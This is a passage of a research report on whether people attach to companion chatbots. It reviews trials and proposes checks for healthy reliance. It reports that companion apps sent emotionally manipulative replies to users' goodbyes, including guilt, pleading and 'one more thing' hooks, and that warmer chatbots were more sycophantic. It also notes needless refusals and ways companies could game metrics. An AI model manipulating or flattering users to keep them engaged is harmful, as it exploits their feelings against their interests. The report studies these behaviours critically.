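A more sceptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that they do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the reviewers found that involvement varied widely and that no single path led from warm feelings to disorder. The reviewers also criticise researchers for blurring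 different concepts and grouping very different machines together. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Those answers are good evidence of companionship, and perhaps of a safe haven, but they do not show that the students became upset without the chatbot or explored more because of it.

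The same objection applies to some of De Freitas's evidence. A bedtime conversation could reflect a wish for closeness or just a habit, and a high rating for closeness is not one of the four signs. Evidence of separation distress is also easy to over-interpret. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* cites work describing a feeling of "incompleteness" in people who cannot reach an AI system. Some researchers read this feeling as a sign of a deeper bond, but people who leave their phone at home may feel much the same.

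The sceptical review also has weaknesses. The original search records did not survive, so the reviewers later checked each source against published records, and they do not present the 12 studies as a complete set. They also covered nothing published after 2025. They conclude that attachment remains unproven, which is a weaker claim than that it does not occur. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, finds the wider literature similarly weak, rating 16 of 22 empirical records as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. But Yan did all the rating alone and did not keep complete search records either.

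Part of the dispute is over definitions. *Human-AI attachment* describes scholars who want researchers to keep strictly to the definition of attachment used for human relationships. Newer scales use looser definitions. The AI Attachment Scale, described in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, has 15 items and drew on 1,259 participants across five studies. Its three dimensions are emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for the AI. They don't include separation distress or a secure base, so a person could score high without being attached in the classic sense.

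The language of addiction is also unsettled. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some scales based on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional with functional dependence. On such a scale, a programmer who can't finish a job without a chatbot might get the same score as a widower who can't sleep without one.

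The comparison with infants can still hold even if users don't form a true attachment to a chatbot. It requires only that people use the chatbot to manage their feelings and that its replies depend on what they write, and both plainly happen. But without true attachment, the comparison lacks an outcome to measure. Infant researchers had a standard test of attachment and good reasons to care about the result. No such test exists for chatbot users, and even a valid one might not help, because it isn't obvious that an adult should have a secure attachment to a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to look for outcomes in the rest of the person's life.

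### Whether a chatbot can rupture and repair

Innovation Toronto's *What the Machine Cannot Repair* (2026), an essay labelled as written by a human with an AI, rejects the comparison at a more basic level. It uses "rupture" for what infant researchers call mismatch, and argues that a companion built for engagement "cannot rupture" because it never misunderstands, tires or looks away. Without rupture there can be no repair, the essay argues, so a child who grows up with such a companion misses the experience of losing closeness and finding it again. The essay is about children's AI toys, and it acknowledges that the research behind it mostly concerns infants and young children.

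Chatbots do get things wrong. More than half of the studies in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* reported repetitive replies, and more than half reported a lack of lasting memory. Meta's characters sometimes refuse requests needlessly, and Meta tracks these refusals. Retry buttons let users replace replies that chatbots get wrong.

A chatbot can also steer a conversation away from where the user wants it to go. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month, for about 75 hours in total. Day had conversational goals that participants did not know about at first. Sometimes it kept asking about a person's feelings, and sometimes it said it was bored and changed the subject. It could give way when a user resisted, or tell a user who was trolling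 it to be serious. Some participants felt pushed, and one said that Day had "a mind of its own". Yun and colleagues conclude that control of the conversation emerged turn by turn between the participants and Day.

Day was a research system, and commercial companions may be more compliant. The study did not test whether these small struggles benefited anyone. But it shows that a chatbot can produce mismatches and take part in resolving them, so the absence of rupture is a design and training choice rather than a fixed property of the technology.

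A narrower and stronger version of the criticism is that chatbots often apologise as soon as a user objects, whether or not the objection is fair. Suppose the student complains that the chatbot took his friend's side in a quarrel, and it immediately agrees that the friend was selfish. The student and the chatbot are matched again, but only because the chatbot gave way, and the student has learned nothing about how his friend saw the quarrel. The friend might have held out for a day before they each conceded something. Users also kept final control over when a chat with Day began and ended, which no child has over interactions with a parent.

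Whether practice with a chatbot helps people repair things with each other is therefore an empirical question. O'Driscoll and Dechant accept that a companion could be a low-risk place to practise conversation, but they think it could equally become a way to avoid anxiety and so keep people from learning to tolerate other people's imperfections. They write that no evidence shows that AI-assisted social skills training carries over into ordinary life.

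### Whether steady availability makes a secure base

Defenders of companion chatbots can answer that attachment theory recommends steady availability. In Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*, the psychology researcher Fan Yang says that systems such as ChatGPT have become "stronger and wiser" and offer a sense of security, and that these qualities resemble the theory's basis for secure relationships. A toddler explores a playground because a parent is sitting on the bench, and would probably explore less if the parent disappeared now and then to build the child's resilience.

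This is a good reply to anyone who objects to availability itself. The mutual regulation model is not an argument for absence either, since the caregiver stays present during mismatches with the infant. The model implies that a partner can be present without agreeing with everything or anticipating every wish. Critics of "frictionless" chatbots sometimes fail to distinguish presence from this kind of accommodation.

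But the parent on the bench also lets the child go. A secure base supports exploration, so the evidence for one is what people do while they are away from it. Feeney's finding that people were more independent when their partners accepted their dependence is consistent with this. A chatbot that comforts the nurse and leaves her readier for her next shift could be a secure base. One that calms the student every night while his friendships lapse is at best a safe haven, and if it also pleads with him to stay, it works against exploration.

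### Four checks

The four checks below are original to this report and are based on the infant findings and the differences above. Nobody has tested them as a set. The first three are worth using only if they predict the fourth.

| Check | Infant measure | Nearest counterpart in chatbot use | What breaks the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after interruption | Distress and self-soothing during the still face; settling in the reunion | Mood and coping during an outage or an agreed break | An adult should be able to settle before the chatbot returns, and the company causes the break |
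| Repair after mismatch | Time to repair, and which partner brings it about | Number of messages from a user's objection to an understanding, and who gave way | A retry button deletes mismatches, and a chatbot may apologise automatically |
| Moderate rather than maximal responsiveness | Contingency, with some of the best outcomes in the middle of the range | How far replies follow the user's mood and opinions, and how steadily | Text has no face or natural timing, and the company sets the level |
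| Better functioning outside the relationship | Attachment and social abilities months later | Change in coping alone, friendships and obligations | Adults start from different levels, and much else affects their lives |

### Recovery after interruption

With adults, a researcher can leave out the reunion and measure only the break. Suppose users rate their distress from 0 to 10 each evening of a week-long break. A simple score is:

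recovery = (worst distress − distress at the end of the break) ÷ (worst distress − usual distress)

The nurse's usual rating is 2. It rises 2 points to 4 on the first evening and falls back to 2 by the last, so she scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1, which is full recovery. The student also starts at 2, but his rating rises 6 points to 8 and falls only 1 point by the end, so he scores 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. The score has no meaning for someone who never became upset. It also needs an accompanying question about what people did. The nurse, for example, rang her sister, whereas someone who switched to a rival chatbot has shown only that they can do without this one.

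*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a similar check. It hypothesizes that trouble adapting to changes in a particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. The editorial presents this as an idea to test, not an established syndrome.

Planned breaks could also distress participants. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that participants who lose access to a chatbot when a study ends may grieve for it. Researchers would have to keep breaks short and get participants' consent in advance, and the people who consent may be those who expect to cope without the chatbot.

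Engagement metrics capture almost none of this. The logs show a gap and perhaps a burst of messages afterwards, which could come from a desperate user or one with a week of news to tell. A company trying to minimise distress during outages could switch everyone to a backup chatbot. Distress would fall, but the check would no longer measure how users cope alone.

### Repair after mismatch

Companies could come closer to computing this check from their own records than any of the others. The retry rate already counts deletions. A classifier could find messages in which users object to a reply, and then count the messages until the user seems understood. Coders would still need to read a sample to see whether the user or the chatbot gave way and whether the objection was fair.

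A company can easily lower a chatbot's average repair time without improving how it repairs serious misreadings. Suppose a chatbot seriously misreads a user 10 times in a month, and each misreading takes 6 messages to repair. If the company adds 30 trivial slips, such as a misspelt name, that the user can correct in one message, the average falls from 6 messages to 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25. The serious misreadings are still as frequent and take as long to repair. A chatbot could also learn to agree with everything, which would leave no objections to count, so a very low number of mismatches should be checked against the conversations themselves.

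### Moderate responsiveness

This check has the weakest evidence, because the midrange finding in infants came from exploratory work and later held up only in part. Its definition must also avoid encouraging neglect. Someone in a crisis should get a prompt and full response, but the chatbot could reasonably be moderate in how much it mirrors the user's mood, adopts the user's opinions and volunteers affection.

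A company could estimate all of these from the text of conversations, but it could not use engagement to find the best level of affection, because people may keep using a chatbot more at levels that are bad for them.

An average would also be misleading. If coders rate the warmth of each reply from 0 to 10, a chatbot that scores 5, 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as one that scores 10, 0, 10 and 0, but the second is unpredictable in a way that can keep people hooked. A company required to show that its chatbot is moderately warm on average could comply by making it alternate between devotion and coldness, which might also increase engagement. Random delays before a reply have a similar effect. De Freitas also associates inconsistent responsiveness with dysfunctional attachment. The check should therefore include how much warmth varies from one reply to the next, after adjusting for changes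 in what the user needs.

### Functioning outside the relationship

The last check is the closest to the definitions of healthy reliance and emotional dependence. Researchers could ask people, when they start using a chatbot and again some months later, whether they can stop when they mean to, get through a bad evening alone, keep up with friends and meet their obligations. They would need a comparison group, since people also lose friends for other reasons, such as moving house or changing jobs. They should also look at how each person's answers change over time, because a housebound man with only one friend may be doing well if he still has that friend a year later.

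Engagement metrics cannot capture this because it happens outside the app. At most, the text of conversations may contain hints, such as a mention of dinner with a friend.

O'Driscoll and Dechant want companies to judge success by users' engagement with people in the real world instead of with the chatbot. This would be an improvement, but a company could game that target too. Its chatbot could urge users to ring a friend just before each survey, or the company could count the urging itself as a success.

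Surveys of current users can also miss people who became more isolated and then quit. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot and 20 of them become more isolated. If 15 of those 20 delete the app before the second survey and everyone else stays, a company that surveys only its current users will find that 5 out of 85, or about 6%, have become more isolated. A researcher who reached all 100 would find 20%.

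## Randomised trials of how chatbots behave

Someone who becomes more isolated after a few months of using a chatbot may already have been withdrawing from friends. Randomised trials address this problem by randomly assigning which chatbot people talk to, or whether they talk to one. Researchers have run several such trials with companion chatbots, most lasting one to five weeks.

The most detailed evidence on how a chatbot's behaviour affects its users comes from a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers gave 2,028 British adults versions of the same chatbot that differed in how much they behaved like a friend.

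### Setting the level of warmth

The team called this quality relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, shows emotion, talks as if it had lived experience, gradually discloses more about itself and signals that it is invested in the user. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and cold.

The obvious way to make a chatbot warmer is to put that in its written instructions, but users can override these by asking it to "act more like a tool". In simulated tests, requests of this kind shifted chatbots with written instructions by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The team therefore used a steering vector, which works inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

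steered activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Kirk and colleagues trained v on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding version, until adding v made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The same requests to change style moved the steered chatbot by less than a quarter of a point.

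The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the ordinary model, a version of Llama 3.1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. But scores on sycophancy tests also rose, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of doses. The warm versions therefore probably agreed with people more, so the trial can't separate the effect of warmth from that of sycophancy.

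Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within each.

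### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the motivation to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel drawn to slot machines every evening despite having stopped enjoying them years ago.

To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week.

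The difference between wanting and liking matters for engagement metrics because companies often treat a return visit as evidence that a user likes the chatbot, when it is evidence that the user wants to use it. A student who means to stop after ten messages may want the next thirty without liking them much.

### What changed over four weeks

The table compares the two warm versions (doses above 0) with the two cold ones (doses below 0). Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

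| Measure | Warm compared with cold, on average | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher | Rose in all groups, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 points higher | Fell in all groups, and faster with warmer versions |
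| Emotional and social health at the end | No clear difference | |

About half of the fall from 11 points to 4 came from people tiring of the warm versions, and half from people growing to like the cold ones. People rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful. A company that chose a chatbot on first impressions would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Meta's preference model has this weakness because it learns from annotators who compare two replies at a single point in a conversation.

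The rise in separation distress is harder to interpret because it came mainly in the final week. On the first three Fridays, participants were facing a weekend without the chatbot, but on the fourth they were about to lose daily access. Their extra sadness may mean that the bond had grown, or only that they were losing more. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to end their conversations after one, two, three or four weeks.

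Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement normally fades and attachment grows in good human relationships. They were concerned because participants also felt less understood over the weeks, whereas people in a deepening friendship would presumably feel more understood.

The team measured emotional health with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The estimated difference between warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable average effect over four weeks is unlikely. Participants felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

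People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people who had only one session, whereas the policy group did better. Talking about feelings may therefore have taken time from something more useful, rather than harming people directly. Everyone in the main trial had a chatbot, so both this interpretation and the conclusion that a month of use brought no benefit depend on the weaker comparison between the two studies.

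Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would be shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took, but 44% said one. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, with roughly 44% of people saying goodbye compared with 28%. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and goodbye rates did not differ on average between warm and cold versions, so some people may have just been polite.

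The team classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it would include someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 5 to 8. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many participants became emotionally dependent. Wanting rose in about two thirds of participants, as one might expect if the end of the study saddened people.

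The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. For every 11 people who had warm, personal conversations instead of cold ones about policy, one more showed it.

### Why the best-liked dose was moderate

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a dose of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The infant studies also found a midrange pattern, but there moderate coordination went with secure attachment, which is a good outcome. Kirk and colleagues use "attachment" for separation distress, reliance, self-disclosure and feeling understood, none of which shows that a person is doing well. Health did not measurably improve.

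A company that made its chatbot more relationship-seeking until people stopped finding it more engaging would end up near a dose of 0.5, which also produced the most attachment. Many companies may already be close to that dose. The team used an automated grader to score 100 language models and estimated that the typical 2025 release was about as relationship-seeking as the study's chatbot at a dose of 0.28.

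The trial's main comparison could also have missed a midrange effect on health. Suppose emotional health improved by 0.1 standard deviations at a dose of 0, by 0.05 at doses of −0.5 and 0.5, and not at all at −1 and 1. The warm and cold versions would then both show an average gain of 0.025, so the comparison would find no difference. Kirk and colleagues allowed for curves in their statistical models but describe no such peak in health. To test for a midrange effect directly, researchers would compare the middle doses with both extremes.

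### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Participants in Kirk's trial were paid to have conversations of a set length, so the trial couldn't show whether people would choose to spend more time with a warmer chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues studied a moment when people can choose whether to keep talking, just after they have said goodbye.

In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. A company could therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

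They then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell from a prepared list. The team repeated this 200 times for each app, and two coders judged whether the companion's reply to each farewell was emotionally manipulative.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, or described physically holding the user back.

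The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 37% across 1,200 "real farewells". This is slightly misleading because the 37.4% average excludes Flourish and no actual users sent the farewells.

Of the five apps that sent manipulative replies when users said goodbye, Chai did so least often, although its published reward models were trained to predict whether a user would write again. The audit therefore doesn't show that training on conversation length leads to such replies. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else.

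### Whether people stay because they enjoy it

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
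|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Grabs the user by the arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |

The often-quoted figure of "up to 14×" comes from the last row, where messages rose from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of more than 14 times the original number. Calculated the same way, time increased about fivefold and words about sixfold. These multiples are large because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

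Participants also rated how they had felt just after the reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed when the companion had one more thing to say. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This pattern fits people writing a quick retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increases.

A second experiment with 1,160 adults compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral goodbye. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after the "one more thing" reply and 51 after the neutral goodbye, while expected enjoyment was about 57 after both. The effect was just as strong after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not require much of a bond with the chatbot.

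The team also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. A company that counts messages would record these repeated goodbyes as further engagement.

This is the clearest case so far of an engagement metric rising without any sign of benefit to the user. However, to measure enjoyment, the researchers asked participants whether they expected to enjoy continuing, not whether they were glad afterwards. They also didn't measure well-being. Because they told participants to say goodbye, some may not have wanted to leave.

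A further experiment only partly supports the possible defence that a company tracking retention will avoid manipulation because it drives users away. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the needy one, 74 after the one that grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after "one more thing", which was no different from neutral. These people were imagining an app rather than using one, but the tactic that prolonged conversations most seems to be the least likely to lower retention.

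### Trials that gave people a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested whether having a companion chatbot at all makes a difference. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, in social health or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

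Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no better on a separate scale of social health. People's own reports of how a chatbot affects their social lives may therefore not be a good substitute for measuring their social health.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of respondents from the word-game group said they had continued playing, while 22% of those from the chatbot group said they had continued chatting. Guingrich and Graziano take this as evidence that the chatbot was not especially habit-forming. That may be true of people assigned a chatbot at random, but people who seek one out could respond differently. The result also shows that retention is a poor measure of social benefit, since the word games retained almost three times the share of respondents although the two groups had not differed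 in loneliness or social health.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants overall became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the same changes might have happened without one.

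People who spent longer with the chatbot reported more loneliness, less socialising, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. This compares an engagement metric directly with dependence, but the comparison is not randomised because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Lonelier people may have talked more. The associations were also small, which suggests that time spent would be a poor way to identify dependent users.

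In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025; also described by Guingrich and Graziano), 89 people used a chatbot socially and emotionally for about ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' view that attachment by itself is not a sign of trouble.

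### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with a human texting partner. Their trial, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, included 296 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely. For two weeks, each student texted an unfamiliar fellow student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam's instructions were to listen, validate feelings and show care.

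According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%. Students who texted Sam, the chatbot, were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in a journal, but they did not become less lonely over the two weeks.

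The message counts would not have predicted this. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting Sam or a person. Sam's messages also contained more empathy than the human partners', so a reward model for empathy would presumably have scored Sam higher.

Li suggests that students missed the chance to give something back. Those who talked to Sam expressed much less empathy towards it than other students did towards their human partners. This fits the mutual regulation model, but the trial did not vary how much support students could give, so it doesn't show that this was the reason. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party, and a third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

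The human pairs also had the advantage of meeting briefly in person before they started texting. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with and had plenty of other people around them. The researchers think a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people did an online, text-based exercise for getting to know a stranger. In emotionally engaging conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. An AI's words can evidently produce closeness within a conversation. The studies did not test whether that closeness reduces loneliness over weeks, especially when people know they are talking to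 an AI.

### Trials that found benefits

Some trials have had better results. De Freitas and three colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that talking to a companion made people less lonely, which they attributed mainly to users feeling heard. In their longest study, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week trial of a wellness companion that also found benefits.

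These findings may be compatible with the null results, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening, much as Sam improved students' moods, without making a person less lonely a month later. The length of a trial also matters. If the warm versions' lead in Kirk's trial shrank steadily, it would still have been between 9 and 10 points after five sessions, so a one-week trial would have missed most of the decline.

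The kind of chatbot probably also matters. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, rates the evidence of benefit as stronger for structured therapeutic chatbots, which deliver set exercises for problems such as depression, than for open-ended companions. A set course of exercises has a natural end, so evidence that it helps does not show that a companion without one is safe to rely on.

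### Which of the four checks trials can address

Of the four checks, trials with a steering vector are best suited to testing moderate responsiveness. Researchers can set several levels of warmth and look for a curved relationship between warmth and users' health, rather than between warmth and the chatbot's appeal. Kirk's trial comes close to this, but it varied only the average level of warmth. Another trial could hold the average constant and vary how much warmth changes from one reply to the next.

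Trials can also measure how well people function outside the relationship. The loneliness and social health scales cover part of this, but none of these trials measured whether people could get through a bad evening alone or still met their obligations. A few weeks of short daily conversations may be too little for friendships to lapse, as the student's did.

None of the trials measured repair after a mismatch. The farewell experiments suggest a way to measure it, because they create a mismatch at a moment the researcher chooses, when the user wants to leave and the companion presses for more. Coders could count the messages until the companion accepts the goodbye and note whether the user or the companion gave way. The same method would work if researchers deliberately had the companion misread the user's mood.

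These designs are weakest at testing recovery after interruption. Kirk's team measured how sad people were when they were about to lose the chatbot, but not how quickly they recovered. They could have measured this by asking the Friday question again a week later. Taking a chatbot away from people who already rely on one would test recovery more directly.

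## What users do when a chatbot is changed or taken away

Companies regularly change or withdraw chatbots that people already rely on, which researchers hesitate to do. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compiles 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The list includes changes short of a complete loss of access to a companion only if they provoked documented complaints, so it leaves out those that users took calmly.

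### How close each interruption comes to the still face

In 11 of the 30 disruptions, the company withdrew a character, a model or the whole service. Such a withdrawal is more like a caregiver leaving for good than like the still-face procedure, in which the caregiver stays in view and soon responds again. At the other extreme, when the companion app SpicyChat disappeared from iPhones, users could still reach the same characters on the web, so the relationship could continue.

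Replika's change in February 2023 comes closer to the still face. After Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika's owner abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app, including for adults outside Italy. The companions still answered other messages but no longer went along with erotic ones. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users took this as a romantic rejection. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes users who called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Unlike a caregiver with a still face, the companions stopped responding in only one respect, and for weeks instead of minutes.

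*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts how OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users typed into the same window as before but got replies from a different model, which many found colder. This is more like a stranger replacing the caregiver than like the caregiver going blank.

A later change to ChatGPT may resemble the still face more than either of these. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation if the user raised a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had chosen. The model changes just when the user is looking for comfort, and this can happen to the same person many times. If the chosen model returns once the subject changes, OpenAI's records contain many short interruptions, each followed by a reunion. Unlike a still-faced caregiver, however, the substitute model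 responds, and some of its replies may be more helpful than the chosen model's.

Two other endings offered no return. The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

| Interruption | What stayed | What stopped | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still face with an infant | The caregiver's presence and gaze | All responses | After about two minutes |
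| Replika, February 2023 | The companion and most conversation | Erotic role-play | Late March 2023, for earlier subscribers |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | The app, with a new model | GPT-4o | The same month |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | Nothing | The whole service | None |
| ChatGPT, February 2026 | The app, with newer models | GPT-4o | None |

### What users wrote after Replika and ChatGPT changed

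De Freitas and three colleagues studied the Replika change and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. As Boles describes, they classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about the two services, covering the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Sadness and anger about loss also became more common, and users of both services wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

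Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers classified the language of the posts and did not assess the users' mental health. De Freitas notes that people who post on Reddit are self-selected and probably heavier users than most. They may have fewer friends offline, which could explain part of their reaction, though he suspects that the design of the apps contributes too.

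The share of negative posts can also rise without any regular contributor becoming unhappier. Suppose a community writes 100 posts in a month, of which 13 are negative. After an update, 40 people who normally only read the forum each add one angry post, while the regular contributors post as before. Now 53 of 140 posts are negative, which is 38%, the same figure as for Replika. The real increase is unlikely to have come entirely from new contributors. Researchers could measure how much of it did by following the same accounts through the change.

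Do and colleagues measured distress more narrowly and across more events. They had enough data to study 19 disruptions, using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. Software classified each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. To account for general shifts in mood, the team also tracked Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

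In an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by about 11%, though the last estimate is also compatible with no change. If 5 in every 100 posts had expressed anxiety before, a 10% rise in the odds would raise that to about 5.5. These effects are much smaller than the swings De Freitas's team found, probably because a complaint about the company counts as negative without being anxious, and because the Replika and GPT-5 changes were unusually notorious.

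Some disruptions seem to have been worse than others. When a company removed or restricted something the relationship depended on, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% and the odds of loneliness by a further 35%. Loneliness also rose more when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. But with only 19 events, a few bad ones could produce these differences. Grief-related language was also more positive after the disruptions that did the most damage to the relationship, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

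### The Soulmate closure and the retirement of GPT-4o

Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice before it closed. The communication researcher Jaime Banks asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. In *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024), she reports that most experienced the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. Many worked through the coming loss with the companion itself, something with no counterpart in the infant research. Most coped by saving their companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform. Syracuse University, where Banks works, says the closure affected thousands of people, so the 58 who answered may well be those who cared most.

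Rebuilding a companion could reflect either healthy reliance or emotional dependence. The nurse might do it because she was fond of the character, and the student because he could not face an evening without one. Banks's questions covered only the days around the closure, so her study can't show who was managing well a month later.

Users also try to restore companions that a company has changed. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who gave an updated model instructions on how to behave, or moved their companion to another service. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) found similar efforts in a Reddit community for people with AI companions. About 22% of the community's discussions about models concerned a companion's personality drifting even though the model version had not changed. In infant research terms, these users notice a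 mismatch and do nearly all the repair themselves. A researcher could time the repair from the first complaint until the user is satisfied or gives up.

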